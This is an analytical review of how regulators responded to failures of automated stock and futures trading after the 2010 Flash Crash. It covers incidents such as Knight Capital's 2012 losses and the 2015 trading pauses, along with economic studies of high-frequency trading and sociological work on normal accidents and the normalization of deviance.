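Even with better records, firms' clocks would often be too imprecise to show which firm acted first. The proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time. If one firm's clock ran 50 milliseconds fast and another's ran 50 slow, their records could reverse the order of two events that happened almost a tenth of a second apart. Some trading platforms could already complete a trade in about 10 microseconds in 2011, according to Haldane. For orders that reached the same exchange, investigators could use the exchange's own records instead.

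### Proposals that regulators dropped or never adopted

The SEC never adopted a minimum lifetime for orders, an idea it had raised in January 2010. A one-second minimum would have prevented market makers from cancelling a bid the moment prices began to fall, so sellers could have relied on the bid for at least that long.

The objection is that fast traders could exploit the delay. Suppose a market maker bids $20.00 for 1,000 shares and bad news lowers the value of a share to $19.98. If the market maker can't cancel the bid, a fast trader can sell to it at $20.00, and the market maker loses $20. At a one-cent spread, it normally earns only $10 from buying and reselling 1,000 shares. It would probably respond by quoting a wider spread or fewer shares, which would hurt ordinary investors.

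The European Parliament supported a minimum lifetime of half a second for orders in 2012, but the EU left it out of the final law. Researchers advising the British government that year doubted that such a rule would help, mainly because it would favor traders who take quotes over those who post them.

No US rule imposes a general speed limit on trading either. IEX, which became an exchange in 2016, voluntarily delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, but traders can use other exchanges. Even with that delay, trading is far too fast for a person to follow.

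The advisory committee had gone further than the regulators on large orders. It questioned whether an execution algorithm should ever be able to keep selling at sharply lower prices without a pause for human review, much as the mutual fund's program had done on 6 May. The committee also suggested charging traders who cancelled large numbers of orders and giving market makers incentives to keep quoting near the market price. Neither idea became a general US rule.

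The CFTC's main attempt to regulate trading programs was Regulation AT, which it proposed in November 2015. It would have required risk controls at exchanges, at the large firms that guarantee trades, and at firms trading heavily for themselves, some of which would also have had to register. The industry objected most strongly to giving the CFTC access to firms' source code without a subpoena. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and instead adopted three broad principles that leave exchanges to decide how to prevent and handle disruptions.

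In 2014 the SEC's chair asked staff to work on regulating HFT firms as dealers, and the effort had mixed success. In 2023 the SEC closed an exemption that had let some of these firms stay outside FINRA. A broader rule, adopted in 2024, would have required more of the firms that regularly provide liquidity to register as dealers, though not to keep buying in a crash. A federal court in Texas struck it down that November.

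Cooperation between the regulators of shares and futures also weakened. The joint advisory committee has been inactive since 2014, according to the CFTC. Barnes pointed out in *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight* (2020) that the two agencies had not developed joint rules for trading that affects both markets, even though the 2010 crash had spread from one to the other.

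### Knight Capital, 2012

The Market Access Rule was already in force when Knight Capital, which had commissioned Angel and colleagues' paper, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012.

According to the SEC's order against Knight, the firm was installing software for a new NYSE service. An employee failed to copy it to one of eight servers, and that server still held an old, unused program. The new software used a signal that had once switched that program on. When customers' orders carrying the signal reached the eighth server, the old program started sending orders to the market. It no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending more.

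Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. It bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. Employees trying to fix the problem removed the new software from the other seven servers, so the old program began to run there too.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where these positions accumulated, but the limit wasn't connected to the system sending the orders. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as urgent alerts, and nobody acted on them.

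The single-stock circuit breakers did little to stop this because they didn't apply until 9:45, 15 minutes after the orders began, and they limited price movements, not the number of shares a firm could buy. The rules for cancelling trades worked as intended. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight had to bear most of its losses. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the Market Access Rule. By then the firm had merged with Getco, another high-frequency trading firm.

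### Almost 1,300 pauses on 24 August 2015

The price bands faced their first severe test on 24 August 2015. Shares had fallen in Asia and Europe, and the Dow dropped by more than 1,000 points in early New York trading. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by about 26 percent at one point, although the index was never down much more than 5 percent.

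Market makers in an ETF normally estimate its value from the prices of the shares it holds. That morning many shares opened late or were paused, so these estimates became unreliable and market makers withdrew. The ETF's price then fell until it reached its own band and trading paused. The auction that followed had few orders, so trading could resume at another bad price and soon pause again.

The bands could also be set at the wrong prices. If a share opened without a trade, the system used the midpoint between the first bid and offer as its reference price. If an actively traded fund worth about $49 opened with a bid of $20 and an offer of $52, its reference price would be $36. Even with the double-width bands used early in the morning, the fund could trade only between $32.40 and $39.60, so the safeguard would block trades at the fair price and allow trades well below it.

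At 9:45 the bands narrowed to their normal width. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) cites a group of trading firms and fund companies that thought this had slowed the recovery. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, which represents brokers and banks, thought the bands had worked that day by limiting panic trading. Both views could be right, since a limit that stops a price from falling too far can also stop it from recovering.

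The exchanges stopped using unreliable opening quotes to set reference prices, and the number of pauses then dropped significantly. No venue may now resume trading after a pause until the listing exchange has held its auction, which it can extend to attract more orders. The exchanges also abolished the wider bands at the opening. They estimated that this could raise the number of company stocks entering a limit state in the first 15 minutes from 1.3 to 5.5 a day, though they expected traders to adapt.

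The evidence that the bands help is fairly good but not entirely consistent. SEC economists found that they reduced extreme, short-lived price movements compared with the earlier circuit breakers, although the result depended on the method. More than 90 percent of limit states ended within five seconds. Another SEC analysis found more pauses and more cancelled trades in less actively traded shares, possibly because it used data from before the exchanges fixed the reference prices.

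In 2024 the SEC rejected the exchanges' proposal to narrow the price bands for more than 2,000 less actively traded funds. The exchanges' statistics combined all the funds, so a small number with heavy trading dominated the results. The SEC thought narrower bands might cause unnecessary trading pauses in the others.

### US Treasuries and sterling

US share-trading rules don't cover government bonds or currencies. On 15 October 2014 the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rose back between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., with no news to explain it. Five US agencies investigated but found no single cause. Fast trading firms did more than half of the trading, and banks and trading firms had both become less willing to offer large amounts at prices close to the market. The main remedy was to collect better data, and since July 2017 brokers have had to report their Treasury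 trades to FINRA.

Sterling fell by about 9 percent against the dollar shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, and recovered much of the loss within minutes. An inquiry by central banks blamed a combination of causes, including heavy selling when few experienced traders were at work, and proposed no new binding rules.

The inquiry also found that CME's automatic pauses, meant as a safeguard, may have made the fall worse. They stopped trading in sterling futures while the much larger currency market stayed open. Some trading programs used futures prices to set quotes or to hedge, and they withdrew when those prices stopped. Barnes reports that the Bank of England also said the pauses may have amplified the fall.

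The same kind of safeguard had seemed to work in the E-mini on 6 May 2010. But in 2011 the advisory committee had doubted that a five-second pause would be enough in every crash, and had recommended that regulators consider a longer second stage. The sterling crash also showed that pausing one market can remove information that traders in another market depend on.

### European shares and two failures in New York

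On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the British regulators' inquiry, the trader typed a number into the wrong field and created a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of it, but the other $189 billion went to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. Sweden's main index fell by as much as 8 percent and recovered most of the loss within minutes.

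Citigroup's system had shown 711 warnings, but only the first few were visible on the screen, and the trader could dismiss all of them at once. The firm had no control that would have rejected the whole basket, and its staff were slow to respond to alerts. The execution algorithm spread the sales out, so the trader had time to cancel most of them. British regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in 2024.

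Two later failures in New York began with the systems that run the market. In one of them, on 24 January 2023, a configuration error in the NYSE's backup system caused the exchange to skip the opening auctions in more than 250 stocks. Some opened at badly wrong prices, the price bands triggered dozens of trading pauses, and the exchange cancelled thousands of trades.

On 3 June 2024 the central system that calculates the price bands published faulty limits for some shares, possibly because of new software. Class A shares in Berkshire Hathaway, which had closed above $600,000, appeared to trade at $185.10. The operators switched to a backup running the previous software, and the NYSE cancelled the trades.

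The market-wide circuit breaker has a better record. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, it stopped US share trading on four days, for 15 minutes each time. The halts did little more than give traders time to think, but trading resumed without a flash crash after each one. Prices kept falling over the month, though traders had real bad news to react to.

### Learning or acceptance

After 2010, US regulators mainly restricted what trading programs could do. A program can't trade a share far outside its recent price range or send orders through a broker without checks. But programs still set most prices, and HFT firms can still stop buying when buyers are most needed. Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026) ranks the SEC's pending proposal to abolish the trade-through rule among the biggest changes to US share trading in two decades, but the proposal would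 not return the work of setting prices and buying shares to people either.

One reading of this record is that regulators learned from the failures, keeping the benefits of automated trading while reducing its harm. They dealt with specific problems, such as stub quotes and brokers' missing checks. The exchanges published data on how the price bands performed and corrected the bands after August 2015, and the SEC rejected a later change because the evidence was weak. Regulators also had good reason to keep automated trading. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that it had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, though some kinds might make periods of stress worse.

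It can also be read as acceptance, because the remedies assume that buyers will sometimes disappear, and regulators dropped or lost most of the proposals that might have made this less likely. Sokol (2016) argues in *High Frequency Litigation* that the national market system has generally improved only after major crises of confidence or jumps in technology. At both Knight and Citigroup, limits or warnings failed to stop a machine, and regulators acted after the damage. The failures since 2010 have been short or confined to a few firms or markets, so there has been little pressure to reconsider how much of the market's work machines should do.

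Regulators were at least partly open about accepting this risk. The advisory committee wrote in 2011 that trouble finding buyers and sellers was an inherent problem in this kind of market, and regulators built safeguards around that assumption. They would be normalizing deviance, in Vaughan's sense, only if they took the quick recoveries since 2010 as proof that the next crash will also be short. Rules and incident reports can't show whether they think this way.

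## Statistical studies of whether automation improved markets

Accepting an occasional crash is reasonable only if automated trading does enough good the rest of the time. Economists have looked for benefits mainly in bid-ask spreads, the accuracy of prices and volatility. They have good evidence that automation made large companies' shares cheaper to trade. The evidence for small companies is weaker, and nobody has a reliable estimate of what rare crashes cost.

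### The case from before and after

Angel and colleagues made the strongest simple case that automation had helped in February 2010, when they wrote that almost every measure of US market quality was better than it had ever been. Average volume had risen from about 3 billion shares a day in 2003 to nearly 10 billion in 2009. Spreads and commissions had fallen, and traders were offering more shares at the best prices. They also thought computerized trading had worked well in the financial crisis of 2008. Computerized strategies had mostly used up liquidity in 1987, through portfolio insurance, but in 2008 they mostly supplied it or moved it between markets, and the exchanges kept working.

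If this account is right, handing the work to machines was justified, because they did it more cheaply and then coped with a panic. But the evidence came partly from the industry, since Knight Capital commissioned the paper and supplied the data for many of its charts. Angel also disclosed industry ties in Senate testimony that December, including a seat on the board of the Direct Edge exchanges and a past role as chair of a Nasdaq advisory board (*Examining the Efficiency, Stability, and Integrity of the U.S. Capital Markets*, 2010). Researchers without such ties agree that trading costs fell, but it is harder to establish why.

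Automation was only one of the changes in those years. Exchanges also cut the smallest price step to a cent in 2001, and a later experiment suggests that the size of the step can affect how well a market works. US regulators raised it from one cent to five for a random selection of small companies' shares. According to the SEC's *Research and Analysis* page, its staff found that market quality got worse in those shares, mainly because of the wider step for quotes. Spreads also depend on volatility, since market makers charge more when prices move sharply. And low trading costs can be a cause of automation as well as a result, because algorithms are easier to use in shares that are already cheap to trade.

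Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, show how misleading the trends can be. They studied 943 NYSE stocks from 2001 to 2005. They couldn't see which orders came from programs, so they measured algorithmic trading by the number of electronic messages relative to the value traded. In the largest companies' shares, the value traded per message fell from about $7,000 to $1,100 over the period.

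A stock's spread tended to be narrower in months when it had more algorithmic trading. But when the researchers controlled for changes that affected the whole market, more algorithmic trading went with wider spreads. The first pattern might therefore reflect anything that made all shares cheaper to trade in those years.

### Automatic quotes at the NYSE in 2003

A natural experiment can avoid this problem. Researchers look for an event that brought automation to some shares before others, for reasons unrelated to how their spreads were about to change. Spreads on the shares not yet affected then show what would probably have happened to the others without automation.

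The NYSE created such an event in 2003. Specialists still had to publish the best bid and offer by hand, and their clerks could barely keep up with the typing. The exchange wanted to display an extra quote for large orders, so it freed up the clerks by letting software publish the best prices whenever the order book changed. This "autoquote" began with six stocks on 29 January. More than 200 others followed over the next two months, and the rest switched on 27 May. A dispute with data companies delayed the extra quote until June, so autoquote was the only change to the market's structure during the rollout.

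Programs could now detect an unusually wide spread immediately and post a better price. Electronic messages rose by about 50 percent in the most active fifth of stocks. Specialists still carried out most trades by hand.

Suppose stock A gets autoquote in February and stock B in May. Between January and March, A's spread falls from 5.0 to 4.2 basis points (hundredths of a percent of the share price), and B's falls from 6.0 to 5.7. B doesn't have autoquote yet, so its fall of 0.3 is an estimate of how much A's spread would have fallen without it. The estimated effect of autoquote on A is therefore 0.8 minus 0.3, or 0.5 basis points.

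Hendershott and colleagues applied this reasoning to 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003. In the largest fifth of companies, autoquote narrowed the gap between the best quotes and their midpoint by 0.50 basis points. Investors' actual trading cost, measured as the gap between the midpoint and the price they paid or received, fell by 0.17 basis points. At this group's average share price of $45.90, that would save about 78 cents of the roughly $17 it typically cost to trade 1,000 shares in those years.

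The researchers then asked who gained. Suppose the midpoint is $20.00 and a customer buys at $20.02. Five minutes later the midpoint has risen to $20.015. The customer paid two cents above the midpoint, but the seller would keep only half a cent if they bought the share back at the new midpoint. The other 1.5 cents went to a customer who bought before the price rose. In general:

cost to the customer = seller's revenue + price movement against the seller

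Traders who posted quotes earned more revenue, although Hendershott and colleagues had expected competition between programs and specialists to reduce it. Perhaps few firms had good algorithms yet. Customers still paid less, because the price movement against the traders who posted quotes fell by more than their revenue rose. Programs had probably become better at cancelling old quotes before better-informed traders could use them. Specialists took part in a smaller share of trading in the largest stocks, so most of the extra revenue probably went to others.

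The study found no reliable effect in the smallest companies, and it had few shares to compare them with because most of them switched on the same day. It also used autoquote to estimate the effect of each unit of algorithmic trading, but autoquote was only weakly linked to the amount of algorithmic trading. The test statistics for that link were between 5.88 and 7.32, and econometricians usually want at least 10. The direct comparison, which gave the 78 cents, doesn't depend on that link.

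Autoquote also added programs to a market where people still worked, so the experiment could show that people and programs together worked better than the old floor, but not that the market would work better without the people.

The results came too late to guide the main decisions. The paper appeared in April 2008, three years after the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, and a journal published the final version in 2011. Hendershott and colleagues knew of no earlier academic work on how algorithmic trading affected overall market quality. In 2005 the SEC had evidence about execution times and trade-throughs, but no test of this kind. Giving machines more of the work may have turned out well, but it happened without such a test first.

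### Other countries and a Canadian fee

*Algorithmic Trading and Market Quality* applied a similar method to 42 share markets between 2001 and 2011. Exchanges began at different times to offer co-location, which lets trading firms put their computers beside the matching engine. The study found that the extra algorithmic trading improved liquidity on average, made prices reflect information better and let large investors complete their orders for less, but also raised short-term volatility. The benefits were larger in big companies' shares, as they had been at the NYSE.

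In 2012, a fee change in Canada made it more expensive to send large numbers of messages, which let researchers study the effects of a reduction in automated trading. Malinova, Park and Riordan found that high-frequency trading firms cut their activity significantly. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) reports that spreads then widened and that small investors and other traders paid more.

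The Canadian result shows what people lose when some automated trading stops. But a charge on messages falls hardest on market makers, who must constantly update their quotes. A firm that waits for other traders' quotes to go out of date can send far fewer messages. The experiment therefore supports automated market making more clearly than it supports HFT in general.

### Whether prices became more accurate

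Brogaard and colleagues studied how HFT firms affect prices. Nasdaq gave them records of its trades in 120 stocks during 2008 and 2009, marked to show whether each side was one of 26 HFT firms. The researchers used a statistical model to split price movements into lasting changes, which they treated as information, and temporary errors.

Suppose a pension fund sells so many shares that the price falls from $20.00 to $19.95, although nothing has happened to the company. An HFT firm that buys at $19.95 is trading against a pricing error and helps to correct it. If bad news then lowers the share's value to $19.90, a firm that sells at $19.95 is trading in the direction of a lasting change. Both trades move the price closer to what the share is worth.

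On average, HFT firms traded in both of these helpful ways, even on the most volatile days, using orders that executed immediately. The orders they left waiting in the book tended to lose money to better-informed traders, though spreads and payments from the exchange more than made up for these losses.

Some traders also lose money in the trades that make prices more accurate. Someone who buys a share at $19.95 just before it falls to $19.90 loses five cents. The benefit to the wider economy may be small, because high-frequency trading firms could predict price changes only over periods shorter than three or four seconds. A company deciding whether to build a factory gains almost nothing if its share price is corrected three seconds earlier.

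The data leave out the HFT desks of big banks such as Goldman Sachs, as well as trades on other exchanges. Nasdaq consulted some HFT firms before it decided to release the records, but no HFT firm had a say in which firms it labelled as HFT. The researchers also note that nobody knows how other traders would have behaved without the HFT firms. People might have corrected the same errors a little later.

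Researchers disagree about whether algorithms increased volatility. The study of 42 markets found that they did, but Hagströmer and Nordén concluded from changes in the price step on the Stockholm exchange that HFT reduced volatility within the day. These results could both be true, since the first covers all algorithms and the second covers HFT firms.

### The cost of speed races

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) point out in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. The consultants estimate that HFT did not reach half of US volume until about 2007. The largest savings therefore came with the early steps toward automation, and it's less clear what investors gained from the later competition to be fastest.

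Aquilina and colleagues measured one cost of that competition. Suppose a share is on offer in London at £10.00. The price of a stock-index future then jumps, and the share is now worth £10.01. Several fast firms try to buy at the old price while the seller tries to cancel the offer. The exchange handles their messages one at a time, so whoever's message arrives first wins.

Ordinary market data show the winner's trade but not the messages that arrived too late, so researchers couldn't see the races. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, where Aquilina and O'Neill worked, used its legal powers to get the failed messages too. The records covered the companies in the FTSE 350 index over nine weeks in 2015. They included 2.2 billion messages, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from NBER, a US economics research organization.

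For the hundred largest companies, the main results were:

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per share per day | 537, or about one a minute |
| Most common gap between the winner and the first loser | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of trading volume in races | About 22% |
| Average value of winning a race | About £2 |

Six firms won 82 percent of the races. They took the old quote about 80 percent of the time but had posted only about 42 percent of the quotes that were taken, so much of the money went from slower firms to the fastest ones.

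Race profits came to 0.53 basis points of the value of trading outside races, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. Investors paid an average of just over 3 basis points to trade, so the researchers calculate that eliminating these races could cut that cost by 17 percent. They estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide.

That worldwide figure is an extrapolation from one autumn's data from one exchange. The results also depend on how close together messages must be to count as a race. With a limit of three thousandths of a second, races accounted for 44 percent of volume in the largest companies' shares. Budish had already proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, a reform that the 17 percent figure supports. The University of Chicago's business school and its research centers funded Budish's work, and the three authors declared no relevant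 financial interests.

Aquilina and colleagues compare the existing market with an electronic market that has different rules, not with human trading. They accept that the change from people to computers lowered costs overall. Their results suggest that investors could have had most of the benefits of automation without paying for the race.

### When the last people left the NYSE floor

By early 2020 people handled only about 1 to 2 percent of US share trading, according to *NYSE Goes All Electronic* (2020), a note from SIFMA, the brokers' trade association. Most of this was in the NYSE's opening and closing auctions. Floor brokers accounted for about 5 percent of the exchange's trading during the day but 33 percent in the auctions. Designated market makers could also correct imbalances by hand.

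On 23 March 2020 the NYSE closed its floor because of the pandemic, leaving trading there entirely to machines. Investors could no longer use a special type of order that floor brokers entered for them in the closing auction. Other traders also had less warning of imbalances between buy and sell orders, because floor brokers had shared that information from 2:00 p.m. and the electronic system shared it only from 3:50. SIFMA understood that more closing orders went unfilled, but it thought the exchange's operations had worked well. The NYSE group's share of US trading was 1.4 percentage points lower in April than in January, a change SIFMA did not consider significant.

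A simple comparison of spreads before and after the closure would be nearly useless, because any change in those weeks could have been due to the pandemic. The VIX, an index of the volatility traders expect, had reached 82.69 a week before the closure, compared with 12.47 at the start of the year, and it averaged about 42 in April.

In *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (2025), Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch compared stocks that had lost floor trading with stocks that had not. Spreads and pricing errors rose in the stocks that had lost it, relative to the others. The researchers also studied two partial reopenings of the floor and concluded that people who meet in person pass on useful information that algorithms lack.

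This is some of the best evidence against handing the last part of the job to machines. The few people who remained were doing work that machines could not immediately take over, and the exchange had kept them where judgment mattered most. However, the NYSE had to switch in the middle of a crisis, and it might have found better electronic substitutes with months to prepare.

### Ordinary days and days of stress

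Haldane accepted in 2011 that high-frequency trading had narrowed spreads, but objected that the liquidity it provided might be an illusion, because it was there in calm markets ("peacetime") and disappeared in times of stress ("wartime"). If he was right, investors would lose that liquidity when they most needed it.

Haldane also warned that the usual statistics could hide the problem. Researchers often divide the spread by volatility to compare calm and turbulent years, as Angel and colleagues did using the VIX. Measured this way, British spreads had fallen from about 0.023 to 0.002 percentage points since 2004. But if a panic quadruples volatility and the spread goes from two cents to eight, the adjusted spread doesn't change, even though an investor who has to sell loses four times as much to the spread. Haldane compared this practice to normalization of deviance, because it makes abnormal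 events look normal.

Haldane's evidence that markets had become less stable also relies on a before-and-after comparison, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of HFT. Volatility was about 10 percentage points higher in 2005–10 than in 1990–2004, and share prices moved together more, but the later period includes the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. Haldane acknowledged that factors other than HFT might explain the pattern.

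Some direct evidence contradicts the charge that algorithms stop supplying liquidity when trading conditions worsen. Hendershott and Riordan (2013) studied Germany's 30 leading shares in January 2008, when algorithms accounted for 64 percent of the volume of limit orders that waited to trade. Algorithms tended to take liquidity when spreads were narrow and supply it when spreads were wide. Brogaard and colleagues likewise found that HFT firms supplied liquidity on the most volatile days and around economic news.

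Other research supports Haldane. Some economists found that during periods of extreme and persistent stress, algorithmic traders cut back their quotes more than human traders did, and that the withdrawal spread to related shares. SEC staff blamed the fund-trading pauses of 24 August 2015 on a jump in trading volume together with a pullback by the firms that usually supply liquidity.

These findings are compatible if programs react differently to moderate and extreme stress. In moderate stress, spreads widen somewhat, so market makers earn more for taking a risk and have a reason to let their programs post more orders. In extreme stress, many programs stop trading, as happened on 6 May 2010. A study of the most volatile days will mostly measure moderate stress, because even those days contain only a few minutes of extreme stress.

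The SEC staff reached a similar conclusion in their August 2020 report, which Congress ordered in 2018. The report reviewed existing evidence, so its conclusions could be no more certain than the studies it relied on. The staff found smaller improvements in bond markets than in shares, and linked the danger in periods of stress to only some types of algorithm. Linton and Mahmoodzadeh (2018), in *Implications of High-Frequency Trading for Security Markets*, also found several likely benefits but warned of possible instability.

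Human market makers have also pulled back during crashes. The NYSE's specialists limited their buying in May 1962, and Nasdaq's dealers stopped answering their telephones in October 1987. Jones (2013), in *What Do We Know About High-Frequency Trading?*, argues that human intermediaries behaved in those crashes much as HFT firms did in 2010, so HFT is not unusually destabilizing. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that human market makers would have kept buying in 2010.

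Comparing the crashes of 1987 and 2010 doesn't show that human and automated markets are equally dangerous. In 2010 the E-mini's steepest fall took less than five minutes, which left people almost no time to find buyers or check what was wrong. But prices recovered within half an hour, which they did not do in 1987. The crashes also had different causes, and no exchange has faced the same shock under both human and automated trading.

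### Why averages can't measure rare losses

A year of US share trading has about 98,000 minutes. If spreads became 50 times wider for 20 of those minutes, the average for the year would rise by about 1 percent, which a small improvement on ordinary days would offset.

Common statistical methods can further hide rare events such as crashes. Hendershott and colleagues replaced the most extreme 0.1 percent of their values with less extreme ones so that a few odd observations wouldn't distort the results. This is sensible for estimating the effect on a typical day, but in a study of a period with a flash crash, it could remove much of the crash from the data.

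A longer record of ordinary trading wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose automation saves investors $1 billion a year, and a severe crash would cost them $50 billion. Automation is worth having if such a crash happens once in 100 years, at an average cost of $0.5 billion a year, but not if it happens once in 20 years, when the average rises to $2.5 billion.

Ten years without a crash are not enough to tell whether the yearly risk of one is one in 100 or one in 20. The chance of a quiet decade is about 90 percent at the lower risk and about 60 percent at the higher. Each year of data lets economists estimate the $1 billion more precisely, but they may still not know whether the risk was worth taking.

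The cost of a crash is uncertain too. Haldane put the fall in US share values on 6 May 2010 at $1 trillion, but prices recovered most of it the same afternoon. When a frightened investor sold at a low price, the buyer usually gained what the seller lost. Lasting damage would come from investors losing trust in the market, or from a crash that persisted and spread to banks and other markets. The Flash Crash caused too little of either kind of damage to provide a good estimate.

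## Interviews, fieldwork and expert reviews on whether failures became normal

The people who run and regulate markets are normalizing deviance if they treat each quick recovery as proof that the market is safe. Rules and price records don't show whether they think this way, so the evidence comes mainly from sociologists who interviewed traders, and from engineers and economists who reviewed automated trading for the British government.

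### The argument that people had stopped seeing the danger

In a review finished in April 2011, Dave Cliff, a computer scientist at the University of Bristol, and Linda Northrop of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argue that traders and exchanges had normalized deviance before the Flash Crash. Exchanges had known for years that prices could move dangerously fast. The London Stock Exchange adopted pauses for individual shares soon after the 1987 crash, and Chi-X Europe, an electronic venue, blocked orders priced more than 20 percent away from the market. In 2008 the Institute of International Finance, a bankers' association, proposed similar safeguards in a report on the subprime crisis, but the US did not adopt them until after the Flash Crash.

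Their evidence of complacency is thin. They write that the proposal "seems to have been actively resisted", but name nobody who resisted it. In 2009 US exchanges had themselves suggested a circuit breaker that would restrict short selling (sales of borrowed shares) when a stock came under stress. And a firm that knew the market was dangerous might still oppose a pause because it would lose business.

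Cliff and Northrop also claim that people then treated circuit breakers as a complete cure. They compare this with NASA, which fixed the shuttle's seals after losing Challenger and then believed the shuttle was safe. Foam insulation had broken off and hit the shuttle on 64 missions before 2003. The shuttle was not designed to withstand such impacts, but staff came to see the damage as a routine maintenance issue. In 2003, a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth.

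A market with circuit breakers could also fail in some new way, and Cliff and Northrop list odd events that might have been warnings. On 1 September 2010, traders sent more quotes than at the peak of the Flash Crash, and no authority investigated. In June 2011, the price of natural gas swung up and down by growing amounts and then fell sharply. Nanex blamed a faulty program.

They were right that the new safeguards could go wrong, as the price bands did in August 2015. But circuit breakers were only one of the remedies. By April 2011 regulators had also banned stub quotes and ordered brokers to check customers' orders.

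### Warnings before the crash

Cliff had used the idea of normalization before the crash. His briefing for the British government, which he first drafted in January 2010, warned that people could normalize deviance in high-frequency trading and that a catastrophe could follow very quickly.

James Angel, one of the three economists whose paper Knight Capital commissioned, was more persistent. *Testimony of James J. Angel* (Angel, 2010) reproduced five warnings he sent to the SEC between May 2009 and 30 April 2010. The first concerned Dendreon, a drug company whose shares fell 69 percent in less than two minutes on 28 April 2009, just before an announcement about one of its drugs. The price soon recovered, but investors with stop-loss orders had sold at very low prices, and Nasdaq let the trades stand.

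That September, Angel compared the SEC to the federal agency that had been warned about hurricanes in New Orleans. In the last letter, six days before the Flash Crash, he proposed an automatic halt on all venues for any share that fell 10 percent in a short time, followed by an auction. He also told the SEC that people would blame it "for ignoring this risk when the inevitable big glitch occurs". In June, the exchanges introduced a rule very similar to the one he had proposed.

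*Impersonal efficiency and the dangers of a fully automated securities exchange* (Beunza, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2011) reports that Daniel Beunza's informants at the NYSE also warned repeatedly in 2009 about relying entirely on algorithms and losing the specialists' obligations. They had an interest in defending the trading floor, but losing those obligations did prove dangerous.

By 2009 several people had noticed the danger and warned the authorities, although they did not foresee the exact failure. Cliff and Northrop accept that hardly anyone seems to have discussed the sequence of events of 6 May 2010. Angel's warnings mostly described a malfunctioning program at a large firm. That fits Knight Capital's losses in 2012 better than the Flash Crash, in which the selling program did what its users had asked.

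The SEC's failure to act on these warnings doesn't prove that it had normalized the danger. Angel pointed out that any exchange halting trading alone would lose business to its rivals, so the exchanges needed the SEC to coordinate them. He also recalled raising a concern about systemic risk, the risk to the financial system as a whole, with an SEC staff member, who replied that this was the Federal Reserve's job. The staff member may still have thought the risk was serious. But the exchanges introduced trading pauses within weeks of the crash, which suggests that the SEC could have arranged them sooner if it had thought the matter urgent.

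### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 near-meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, even if nobody is complacent. The parts of these systems interact in unexpected ways that operators can't immediately understand. The parts are also tightly coupled, which means that a change in one quickly affects the next and leaves little time to intervene.

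Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh (not the *Financial Times* reporter quoted earlier), applied this theory to the Flash Crash in his 2011 London Review of Books article *How to make money in microseconds*. People need time to find out what has gone wrong in a complex system, and they don't have it when the system is also tightly coupled. A person takes about 140 milliseconds to react even to a sudden sound. At the time of the article, a message took about 16 milliseconds to travel by cable from Chicago to the NYSE's computers in New Jersey, so eight messages could arrive one after another before anybody reacted to the first.

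The most extensive fieldwork supports the description of markets as tightly coupled. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (2022) draws on 189 interviews that Min, Borch and their colleagues carried out at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020. Most of the interviews took place at firms that specialize in algorithmic trading. These firms' programs watch the order book, respond to changes that other programs have made, and carry price changes from one exchange to another.

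The theory also fits the reconstructions of 6 May, in which no single program had to malfunction for prices to collapse. But it doesn't predict how often such accidents happen. Perrow called them normal whether they are common or rare, so neither a quiet decade nor a bad one would refute the theory. MacKenzie adds that nobody has tested it very systematically.

Cliff and Northrop call the Flash Crash a "normal failure" and also blame normalization of deviance. Both explanations could be right, but they need different evidence. Evidence that markets are tightly coupled does not show whether traders had become complacent. The remedies also differ. Regulators can investigate near misses more carefully if people misread them, but if the market is too tightly coupled, even perfectly alert people will need more time or fewer connections between its parts.

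### Careful firms in a fragile market

Other researchers are more optimistic than Perrow. They study high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers, which do dangerous work for long periods with few accidents. Staff there look for small failures, distrust simple explanations and let the person with the most relevant knowledge take charge, whatever their rank.

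Min and Borch found similar habits at Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff whose machine-learning programs trade mainly futures at CME. They interviewed 18 people there, visited three times and read 324 pages of internal documents.

In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both transatlantic cables that the firm used to monitor its programs. The programs ran on a computer in CME's data center and could keep trading. Staff found a slower way to monitor them, decided that it wasn't good enough and used the "kill switch" to stop all trading in that market. When the network came back about twelve hours later, they checked every order and reviewed how they had handled the problem.

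This is close to the opposite of normalizing deviance. Staff stopped because they could no longer watch the programs properly, rather than taking the programs' continued good behavior as a reason to carry on. Min and Borch think Tyler Capital has probably gone further in this direction than most firms, so its competitors might not have done the same.

Even this firm took almost 30 minutes to stop trading. That can be far too long, since Knight lost about $10 million a minute in 2012. However, Min and Borch expect that most firms would react faster if the trading programs themselves had failed.

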